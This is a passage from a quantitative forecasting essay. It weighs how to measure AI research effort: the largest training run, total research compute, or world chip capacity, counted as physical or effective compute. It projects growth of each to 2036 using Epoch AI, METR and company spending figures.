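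OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If research again gets half of that and a chip-hour still costs $2, research compute comes to 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra took just under 10²⁷ FLOP, or about 9% of that total, and GPT-4.5 accounted for about 8% of OpenAI's research spending in 2024. On these rough numbers, total research compute was a similar multiple of the flagship run in both years. The multiple must have been higher in 2025, when research spending rose and the flagship run shrank, so it can change a good deal from year to year without trending up or down.

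### Research compute and the length of tasks

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a separate argument for this series. It links research compute to a measure of AI capability from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times people on software tasks and finds the length of task that AI agents complete half the time. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Davidson's isolated observer can't see these measurements, so they don't belong in the prior, but they may help show which input drives progress.

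Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025, using its tax filings as a non-profit and Epoch AI's data. They converted dollars to FLOP much as above, with some guesswork about chips, prices and utilisation. On a logarithmic scale, research compute and task length both follow roughly straight lines with nearly the same slope.

Their theory explains why the lines might be connected. Let Y be the task length, C the compute for training a model, E the compute for experiments, and S a multiplier for better algorithms. The theory has two equations:

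**Y = h(S × C)**

**dS/dt ∝ S^(1−β) × E^λ**

In the first equation, task length is a smooth function h of training compute adjusted for algorithms. The second is a Jones equation for the algorithms, with experiments as the only input. A positive β means each proportional gain is harder to find than the last.

Write g for the yearly growth rate of each quantity, and ε for the percentage by which Y rises when C rises by 1%. The first equation gives g_Y = ε × (g_C + g_S). Dividing the second by S makes g_S proportional to E^λ ÷ S^β. This ratio settles down only when S^β grows as fast as E^λ, which happens when g_S = (λ/β) × g_E. The last step assumes that training and experiments both grow at the same rate as total research compute, g_R. Then:

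**g_Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g_R**

Since g_Y and g_R were both constant from 2018 to 2025, ε must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of research compute halves the growth rate of task length. Whitfill and colleagues put ε at about 0.45 and take λ/β to be about 0.95, so ten times the research compute makes tasks nearly eight times as long, whatever the starting level. Davidson needed this kind of power law to give each 1% increase the same chance.

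Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family differ in size but share the same algorithms, so comparing them isolates the effect of training compute. They measured task length directly for the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred it from benchmark scores for the Qwen models. They then fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate constant for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope accounted for 0.906 of the variation that the constants left unexplained (the shared-slope R²). This rose to 0.949 when they replaced each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same training loss (the error that training reduces). They did this because the Llama models all learned from the same data, whatever their size.

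The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude, but it tests only the effect of training compute. It doesn't test the step from E to S, which would justify counting experiments. The straight lines for OpenAI don't test that step either, because training runs, experiments and staff all grew fairly steadily over those years, and two steadily growing quantities always look proportional.

The assumption of equal growth is also weaker than Whitfill and colleagues suggest. They show that the error from dropping it is proportional to the share of experiments minus 0.95 times the share of training, so it would vanish if research compute were split about evenly, which they call plausible. But with a tenth going to training, as in Epoch AI's estimates, the difference is about 0.8. If all the extra compute in some year went to experiments, task length would grow a little over half as fast as the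 formula predicts.

In this theory, task length depends on the OOMs of training compute plus 0.95 times the OOMs of experimental compute. A forecaster who accepts the theory should therefore give the two nearly equal weight, even though experiments use nine times as much compute. Total research compute mostly tracks experiments, and the largest run tracks only training, so an average of their OOMs would come closer to that weighting than either series alone.

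In the theory's best-known use, Whitfill and colleagues made a forecast from OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030. They assumed that spending would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate afterwards and that FLOP per dollar would improve at its past rate. Compute growth would then slow from about 2028, and AI would reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, as the old trend predicts. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because more of the required progress falls in the slow period. If ε declines as models grow, as the levelling-off among the largest models suggests it might, the delays are longer, and one-week tasks come seven years late instead of two.

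OpenAI has raised its spending plans since then. It gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion in February 2026, and a July presentation put the figure at $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). If it spends that much, the slowdown should be milder than forecast.

The forecast also assumes that AI systems can't speed up algorithmic research without more compute for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues checked what happens if progress depends on human researchers as well as compute, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6× a year. In that case, halving compute growth cuts the growth of task length by about 45% instead of 50%. But the check counts only human labour, and by 2026 AI agents did much of the labour in AI research.

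### AI agents that do research

In mid-August 2026, AI agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 each.

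AI agents that write code for new models and monitor training runs use inference, as serving customers does, but their compute belongs in total research compute because they are doing research work. The argument against including it is that the agents do the work of researchers, whom Davidson counted in a separate series. If the agents' compute is included, the compute series rises whenever a company moves a task from a person to an agent, even if the amount of research stays the same.

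Whether the series counts compute used by agents matters little for now. The usage figures imply an average of at least $940 per researcher per day, or about $235 million a year for every thousand researchers, which is around 1% of a $25 billion research budget. Epoch AI found that this spending was recently doubling about every month. Had it kept doubling until mid-December, it would be about 15% of the budget, and leaving it out would lower the series by only 0.07 OOMs. If agents came to use half of all research compute, leaving them out would lower D by 0.3.

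Agents may also use chips that would otherwise run experiments, which leaves total research compute unchanged. Researchers move compute between uses quickly. When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models in August, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59% within a week, and work on other models used about 85% of the freed chips.

Inference that one company sells and another uses for research is harder to count. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models to train its own. Company accounts will miss such research, because the seller books it as inference and the buyer, which used the output as synthetic data, may not book it as compute at all.

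The split between research and inference also differs between companies. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, so research took about 60%. Downing reports that less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving customers in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's research share instead fell, from about three-quarters in 2024 to half in 2025. A forecaster who applied one company's split to the whole industry, or one year's split to the next, would misestimate the growth of research compute.

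### Which developers to count, and from when

OpenAI's research compute from 2024 to 2026 adds up to about 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and earlier years add little. Other developers together used much more. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 28% of the computing capacity of the five largest frontier developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) and, by Epoch AI's estimate, 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute. If all five devoted the same share of their compute to research, their total research compute would be 3.5 times OpenAI's, or about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

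Adding up the companies' research compute assumes that each company explores something new. Competing companies probably run many of the same experiments in secret, in which case the sum counts one attempt several times. Counting only the leader's compute errs the other way by treating everything the others find as a copy. The two counts differ by at most 0.55 OOMs for F, and by less for D. Even if the other four companies caught up with OpenAI by 2036, the sum would rise from 3.5 to 5 times the leader's compute, a gain of 0.15 OOMs.

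The lack of data before 2018 is a bigger gap. Whitfill and colleagues' series begins that year, so the forecaster has to guess the field's compute for the previous six decades. Davidson's start point is the compute that $1 bought in 1956. Measured from there, the five developers' total gives an F of 23.0. But $1 was a guess for a single system, and the whole field surely used more. If it used $100 worth, F is 21.0, and if $1,000 worth, 20.0. For comparison, F for the largest run is 21.2.

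So nobody knows whether the multiple has risen or fallen since 1956. In the early decades many researchers ran small programs and no single program used much compute, which suggests that the multiple was high at the start and that F is smaller today. A forecaster who starts counting at a level that AI passed only in the last decade avoids most of this problem, because the records since then are much better.

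### Growth to 2036

If research spending grows at the same rate as the cost of the largest cluster, the forecasts for the largest run also apply to total research compute. The results differ slightly because this series is a running total.

| D, in OOMs | Slow | Median | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 1.8 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Total research compute | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.2 |

The gap is widest in the slow forecast, where spending stops growing after 2030 but research continues. These figures assume that the share of compute used for final runs stays constant. D would be 0.3 lower if that share doubled by 2036, perhaps because developers put far more compute into reinforcement learning on finished models, and 0.3 higher if it halved. OpenAI reports that each of its active experimenters ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since it began counting in January 2025, though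 its compute had also grown. If agents keep making experiments easier to run, the share is more likely to fall than rise.

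## Counting effort by world computing capacity

The third series measures effort by world computing capacity, regardless of who is doing research. A forecaster who uses it assumes that AGI will come when somebody tries the right idea on enough computation, and that we can't say in advance who that will be or whose machines they will use. On this measure, effort grows whenever people install more computers, whatever they bought them for.

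The history of AlexNet gives some support to counting effort by world computing capacity. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto trained this image classifier, which turned most of the field towards neural networks, on two graphics cards made for video games. A measure of research compute would include only those two cards, but they existed, and were cheap, because millions of people played games.

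The series is also easier to build than research compute, because chip companies publish their revenue and sometimes their shipments.

### All computers or only AI chips

Martin Hilbert and Priscila López published the standard estimate for all computers in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011). They found that the world's general-purpose computers could perform 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions a second in 2007, and that this capacity had grown 58% a year since 1986, or 0.2 OOMs a year. At the same rate, it would reach about 4 × 10²² by the end of 2026. This figure is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best, because it extrapolates over 19 years and an instruction is only loosely comparable to a FLOP.

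Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers the narrower version, the dedicated AI chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It totals them in H100-equivalents, based on each chip's rated 8-bit operations per second.

AI chips are the better guide to growth from now on, because nobody trains large models on phones and office computers. But they can't be used for a count that begins in 1956 or 2000, because none existed then. Proportional trials can't start from zero, so a forecaster who wants a long record has to use all computers for the early years.

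The series can count either installed speed, in FLOP per second, or total operations performed to date, in FLOP. The two grow together while speed grows at a steady rate. If growth stops, installed speed stays flat while total operations keep rising, as total research compute does. Trying an idea uses operations, so the total better fits the claim behind this series, but installed speed is measured directly in the data.

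### Chips sold and chips running

The totals below, in millions of H100-equivalents, come from adding up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates to September 2025. The total for the end of 2025 is Epoch AI's own rough figure, and the last row is an extrapolation.

| Year | Sold in the year | Sold to date | Growth in yearly sales | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 | 0.3 | | |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4.6× | 5.6× |
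| 2024 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 4.1× | 4.4× |
| 2025 | about 13 | about 20 | about 2.5× | about 2.9× |
| 2026 (estimate) | 33 | 53 | 2.5× | 2.7× |

The early growth rates are somewhat too high, since the sums leave out chips sold before 2022 and the smaller designers before 2024. (Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* also gives 20 million as the number of chips shipped by late 2025. That the two totals match is a coincidence: a weak chip counts for a fraction of an H100, and a strong one for more than two.)

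Epoch AI reports that computing capacity has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. It fitted this rate to quarterly sales, so the figure describes growth in additions to the stock, not in the stock itself. A newer Epoch AI fit finds that additions grew roughly 6× in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived along with the first rush of demand after ChatGPT, and have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. The newer rate is the better starting point for a forecast. It is also close to the longer record for Nvidia alone. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3× a year since 2019.

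The stock of chips can grow at a different rate from annual additions. Its growth factor each year is one plus the ratio of new chips to old ones. In 2025 about 13 million H100-equivalents were added to 6.9 million, so the stock grew 2.9× although additions had grown only 2.5×. When growth in additions slows, the stock keeps growing faster than additions for a while, because existing chips date from years when sales were much smaller. If additions keep growing 2.5× a year, the stock will grow 2.7× in 2026 and 2.6× in 2027, then settle at 2.5×. Even if sales stayed at their 2026 level, the stock would grow 1.6× in 2027.

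Two Epoch AI figures support the estimate for 2026. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 0.8 million a year earlier. Epoch AI also estimated that total computing capacity grew 2.6× over a year, though in May 2026 it had expected growth nearer 3×. Growth of 2× to 3× would put the total at 40 to 60 million.

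Some of these chips are not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a delay of one or two quarters between sale and use. On that assumption, 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running then. With the same delay, about 33 to 42 million would be running at the end of 2026. Retired chips barely affect these figures while the stock is growing this fast.

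H100-equivalents measure theoretical speed, which can differ considerably from useful work. For example, Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6×.

### How much of it works towards AGI

Most AI chips are used for something other than research towards AGI. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. These estimates total 6.1 million, or between 38% and 51% of the AI chips then running. The DeepMind and Meta figures are the least certain, because Google and Meta don't disclose how they divide their chips between their AI labs and the rest of their business.

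These companies also use their chips to serve customers. If half of the 6.1 million were used for research, as at OpenAI in 2025, that would be about 3 million, or a fifth to a quarter of the running total.

The rest of the world's AI compute has many uses. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reports that around half of Google's machine-learning capacity went to its cloud business. In mid-2025, Meta used about half of its chips to choose advertisements and posts for its users. Smaller developers, companies running freely available models, and work on images, audio, biology and robotics probably account for much of what remains. Some of this compute is used to try new ideas in AI, but the compute that ranks Instagram posts is not.

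One argument for this series is that a chip doing other work today could do research tomorrow. Owners do move their chips. Meta turned sharply towards advanced AI in late 2025, and in 2026 SpaceXAI rented its whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. The argument is weaker if it assumes that anyone can use this capacity. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so people without a contract with one of them have few machines to choose from.

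Idle or irrelevant capacity would not affect F and D if it stayed a constant share of the total, because they are ratios. But the share is changing. OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, which was 6.6% of all those sold by then. Its share was 5.6% a year later and 8.7% at the end of 2025. The rise has probably continued, because spending on compute has been growing 3× a year at OpenAI and 4× at Anthropic, while the large cloud companies have been increasing their total investment by about 70% a year.

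The leading developers' share of the world's AI compute can't keep rising for long. Epoch AI considers a case where the top two developers start with 20% and grow their compute a third faster than the world total. Their share reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's.

Research as a whole has just as little room to increase its share of world capacity. If it uses a fifth to a quarter of running AI chips today, using all of them would add only 0.6 to 0.7 OOMs. Over a decade, the choice between research compute and world capacity can therefore raise D by at most that much.

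### Growth to 2036

World computing capacity depends on total investment in AI chips and data centres, which Epoch AI expected to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The forecasts below start from that sum and the 2026 estimates in the table above, and again assume that a dollar buys 1.35× more computing speed each year. That rate may be too high, because part of the past improvement came from chips that work with shorter numbers, and Epoch AI thinks there is little room left to shorten them.

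| Growth in yearly spending | None | 20% a year | 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending in 2036 | $1 trillion | $6 trillion | $29 trillion |
| D for installed speed, in OOMs | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| D for operations to date, in OOMs | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

Retiring chips after six years would lower these figures by less than 0.1. The D for operations is higher because the chips performed few operations before 2025, so a few years at today's capacity add a lot to the total.

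Spending can't keep growing at its recent pace of 70% a year, which would take it to about $200 trillion in 2036, more than the world economy now produces. Even in the 40% column, spending on AI hardware reaches about a quarter of today's world output, which is hard to imagine unless AI has already made the economy grow much faster. The middle column is the most reasonable central case.

### A ceiling on the other two series

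World capacity is useful even to a forecaster who rejects it as a measure of effort, because neither a training run nor a research programme can use more compute than exists. Take the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, and a year has 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds. At 30% utilisation, which is within the 15% to 35% range that Denain and Wu assumed for training, the chips would perform:

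**2 × 10⁷ chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.3 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year**

At 8-bit precision the H100's rating is 1.98 × 10¹⁵, according to Epoch AI, and the ceiling doubles.

Grok 4's training run, the largest at the time, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the ceiling was 2.6 OOMs higher. If the largest run grew 5× a year and the stock of chips 3.3×, the gap would shrink by 0.18 OOMs a year and close in about 14 years.

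The newer figures bring that date closer. With 53 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2026, the ceiling is about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 2.7 OOMs above GPT-6 Astra. If training runs grow 5× a year and the chip stock grows 2.5× a year, the gap would close in nine years.

No developer could use all the world's chips. OpenAI had less than a tenth of them at the end of 2025, and a run confined to a tenth would reach its ceiling in under six years. A run confined to Meta's Prometheus, the largest data centre in May 2026, would reach it in just over four. Prometheus had 760,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count, about 4% of the world's running total. However, Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, found that the record for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3× a year, which is faster than chip sales have grown.

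All of these dates assume that the largest run keeps growing 5× a year, which developers can't afford for long. In the median forecast, the largest run grows by 3.1 OOMs by 2036, while the world's installed AI capacity grows by 2.3 OOMs if spending rises 20% a year. The largest run would then use just over 1% of the world's AI computing capacity for a year, so money limits it more than the number of chips does.

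Research compute is much closer to its ceiling because research already uses a fifth or more of the world's hardware. It can outgrow the operations of all AI chips by at most about 0.7 OOMs, which caps its D at 3.3 if spending rises 20% a year and at 3.8 if spending rises 40%. The median forecast for research compute was 3.3, so it would require nearly every AI chip in the world to do research by 2036. The fast forecast was 4.2, which is too high even with spending of $29 trillion a year. It wrongly assumed that research spending could grow as fast as the cost of the largest cluster. A single cluster can grow 500-fold because it starts as a tiny part of the world's hardware.

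### Counting from 2000

If computation is what matters, years without enough of it should perhaps not count as failures. Joseph Carlsmith, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If AGI needs about as much computation as a brain, no one could fairly test an idea for AGI before machines that fast were available. Around 2000, that speed first became available for $1 billion, which a government or a very large company can spend on a single project. Davidson used 2000 as his late start point.

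His price figures give roughly the same date. If the 11-OOM fall in prices between 1956 and 2020 was steady, a dollar bought about 2.4 × 10¹³ FLOP in 2000, and a year of computing at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second cost about $1.3 billion. The date is uncertain, however. At that pace, prices fell tenfold every six years, so either a budget of $100 million or a brain estimate ten times higher would move the start to about 2006.

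Nobody spent $1 billion on an AI system in 2000, so a forecaster who cares about what developers did will want a later start. For the largest training run, Davidson starts two of his four compute models at about 10²¹ FLOP. He reasoned that a developer would need to run an AGI for at least two weeks to find its faults, and two weeks at the speed of a brain takes about that much computation. The 2000 start therefore suits world capacity, which measures what people could have used, and 10²¹ FLOP suits the largest run. Both starting points depend on comparing AGI's computing needs with the brain's. If clever programs could reach AGI on much less computation, the failures of the 1960s and 1970s should count too.

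Davidson gave a start date of 2000 a weight of 15% in his central estimate, with the rest on 1956, and a weight of 80% in his high estimate. The start date matters most when the first-trial probability is high. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 for calendar years, converted to researcher-years, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raised his estimated probability of AGI by 2036 from 15% to 25%.

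Working back from Hilbert and López's figures puts world computing capacity at about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ instructions a second in 2000. General-purpose computers and AI chips now total perhaps 9 × 10²², so F is 5.5 OOMs. This figure is fairly robust, since counting only AI chips in the current total would still give 5.3.

An estimate starting from 1956 is much less certain. Extending the 58% growth rate back to that year gives about 5 × 10⁸ instructions per second and an F of 14.3. The few computers of 1956 almost certainly could not run that many, so F is more likely 15 or 16. That is still well below the 21.2 for the largest run, which starts from one dollar's worth of compute rather than all the world's computers.

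## Physical or effective compute

In a physical compute series, a FLOP from 2012 counts the same as one from 2026. Developers get far more out of the later one because they have found better algorithms and training data. Software progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from software progress since a reference year.

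Suppose the reference year is 2020 and the compute needed for any given capability falls 3× a year. A model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP in 2020 then has an effective compute of 10²⁴ FLOP. A model trained on 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022 has an effective compute of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because methods are nine times as efficient by then and an equally capable model would have taken 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train with 2020 methods. Between the two models, physical compute grows by 1 order of magnitude and effective compute by 1.95.

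With 2022 as the reference year, the two runs come to 1.1 × 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and the growth is still 1.95 OOMs. The reference year therefore has no effect on F or D, provided that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small runs as in large ones. (There is good evidence that they don't.)

In OOMs, growth in effective compute is growth in physical compute plus software progress. Ten years of software progress at 3× a year add 4.8 OOMs to D. The median forecast for the largest training run has a physical D of only 3.1, and the central forecasts for the three series differ by at most about 1 OOM. Choosing between physical and effective compute therefore changes D more than choosing among the series does.

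### Two ways to measure software progress

The more direct method is to fix a score on some test and record, year by year, the least compute anyone has needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image classifiers in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They fixed the score at the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 model, and re-ran 15 later open-source models. By 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen by a factor of 44, or a factor of about 1.7 per year.

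The estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends on the target score. Early models can reach an easy score with a little extra compute, so better algorithms seem to contribute little. They might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard score, so better algorithms seem to explain nearly all of the improvement. Epoch AI found that the choice of score alone can change the estimated rate by about a factor of ten.

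The method's estimate also depends on which models define the line. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points implies that software improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, per year. Much of the drop in compute is probably due to Grok 4 using its compute inefficiently.

The other method fits a statistical model to many AI systems at once. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It fitted scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its training compute, and let efficiency improve over time. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew a little under 3× a year.

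This approach uses more data, but the model assumes that all developers at a given date are equally skilled, when some have better algorithms and data than others. If the better ones also train the larger models, the fit can count some of the effect of skill as an effect of compute. Parker Whitfill, who worked on the forecast of AI task lengths, argued that the true rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

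A newer statistical model replaces error on text with a broad score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests and 179 AI models into a single capability scale, and then fitted this relation:

**capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b**

The slope k is the gain in capability from extra compute when the software stays the same, and b is the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models within a generation share one recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, the increase in the natural log of compute that would have raised capability as much as a year of better software. Since e^1.77 is 5.9, a year of software progress was equivalent to using about 6× as much compute.

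The weak point is k, which varies between Llama generations. The first two generations give 5× and 4× a year, while Llama 3.1, with a k of 0.12, gives 20×. Each generation has only four models. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 differed and trusted it less, but they had no firm reason to drop it.

### Estimates from 3× to 20× a year

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI who worked on both statistical models, compared the available estimates in 2026. His best guess was 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The table lists his guess beside the main estimates, and the last column shows how much each would add to D over ten years.

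| Estimate | Method | Software progress per year | Interval | OOMs in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 4.8 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model | 3× | 2× to 40× | 4.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical models | 6× to 20× | 2× to 50× | 7.8 to 13.0 |
| Scher, 2025 | Fixed scores | 16× (median) | 2× to 200× | 12.0 |
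| Anson Ho, 2026 | Judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× | 10.0 |

Scher's interval and the one for Anson Ho's guess are 80% intervals, and the others are 95% intervals. Scher's interval is for his overall guess of 20×, which is a little above his median. The 2024 interval uses updated data and is much wider than the one in the original paper.

Anson Ho guessed higher than the oldest estimates partly because they leave out post-training, the extra training developers give an existing model, for example to make it reason step by step. He and a colleague estimated that the gain from the first reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests was equivalent to using about ten times the training compute. Developers publish little about post-training compute, so nobody has a reliable trend for it.

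A comparison of two OpenAI models suggests a lower rate, 2× to 5× a year. The newer model, gpt-oss-20b, was released in 2025 and took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, but scored much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Developers may also train models to do well on popular tests without improving them as much at other work, which would inflate every estimate in the table.

The fixed-score estimates are also biased for this purpose, because they measure how fast developers catch up with an existing capability, while a forecast of AGI depends on the rate at the frontier. Catching up is easier than getting there first, since followers know that the goal is possible and can often train on the leader's outputs. This is a reason to give Scher's figure less weight than the statistical ones, and to treat 10× a year as nearer the top of a sensible range than the middle. At the lower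 end, 3× is easier to defend but probably misses some post-training gains.

### Progress without more training compute

The case for effective compute is that physical compute missed much of what happened after 2023. The compute used in the largest training run grew about 4.7× a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and only about 3× a year from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, yet AI systems improved faster in the later period. Ho, Denain and colleagues found a break around April 2024, when the frontier's growth on their capability scale rose from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year. Their method is unreliable by itself, since it also found a break in 38% of simulated histories that had none. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models.

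In 2025, capability rose with little growth in training compute, most clearly with GPT-5. With software progress of 10× a year, effective compute adds about 230 trials in such a year even if the largest run doesn't grow.

Outsiders can only estimate training compute, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on Anthropic's internal data on test scores, training compute and staffing. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with the data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, the speed-up was 1.9×, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 2.8×.

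The main finding for the choice of unit is that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident of this. METR was less sure of the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI systems helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimated speed-up also falls to 1.4× when METR includes models from other developers.

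If overall progress doubles in speed while training compute keeps growing at the same rate, software progress must more than double. Let c be the yearly growth in training compute and s the old rate of software progress, both in OOMs, and suppose capability rises with the OOMs of effective compute. The new rate of software progress is then 2(s + c) − c, which is 2 + c/s times the old one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts this ratio at about 2.5 to 3. If training compute grows 5× a year and software previously improved 10× a year, the ratio is 2.7, and software at Anthropic would now be improving about 500× a year. Extrapolating that rate over a decade would be unwarranted, and a figure this large is also a reason to doubt one of the inputs.

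There are other explanations for the speed-up. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a comment thread begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. If Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning training, only later, the industry's frontier has sped up once, and a forecaster should use the rate since 2024. If AI assistance is the main cause, the rate could keep rising. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that Anthropic had good reason to expand its research compute in step with AI assistance, and that allowing for this reduces the share of the acceleration due to AI to below half.

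If growth in research compute explains much of the speed-up, as Tadepalli argues, then total research compute already captures that part of the speed-up in physical units. METR's finding is evidence against measuring effort by the physical compute of the largest run, but not that every series needs a software adjustment.

### Gains that depend on scale

Effective compute assumes that software progress multiplies the value of compute by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption on small language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They compared the Transformer, the network design that nearly all language models have used since shortly after its invention in 2017, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. For each design, they trained models of many sizes and fitted a curve relating error to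 training compute.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. Anson Ho reports figures from an earlier version of the paper, in which an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained on 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as much to match one trained on 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending the curves to 10²³ FLOP and adding other improvements since the LSTM gives a total gain of more than 20,000×. The current version gives measured gains of 7.9× and 29×, and extrapolates to a total of 3,360× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

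The Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grows with scale because their fitted curves have different slopes. The part of the error that training can remove scales as compute to the power −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. The compute that an LSTM needs to match a Transformer therefore grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage by 10^0.39, or about 2.4.

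Most other improvements since 2017 were small and did not depend on scale. Of the 3,360×, the move from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for 352×, and a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training data accounts for another 3.7×. All other changes together account for 2.6×. On a logarithmic scale, the two large changes make up 88% of the total. So a researcher in 2023 could measure rapid software progress even if nobody had invented anything for years, because larger training runs gained more from the same two ideas.

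If all software progress worked this way, as a fixed power of physical compute, effective compute would grow by 1.39 OOMs for every OOM of physical compute, in both the past and the future. F and D would both be 1.39 times as large, and the probability would not change if M rose in proportion. For the largest run, D would rise from 3.1 in physical compute to 4.3 in effective compute, compared with 13.1 if software kept improving 10× a year regardless of what happened to compute.

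Because efficiency gains can depend on scale, the choice of reference architecture also affects measured progress. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. The efficiency gain of this series grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at about 2× relative to ordinary Transformers, so its growth is zero by that measure. A forecaster who chose 2012 as the reference year would report fast software progress for these models, while one who chose 2020 would report almost none.

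*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an alternative model of an extreme case, in which a better algorithm raises capability only if the developer has enough training compute to use it. Even a sudden large improvement in algorithms would then have a limited effect until larger clusters existed. This matters for forecasts to 2036 because software progress that depends on scale would slow along with the growth of training compute.

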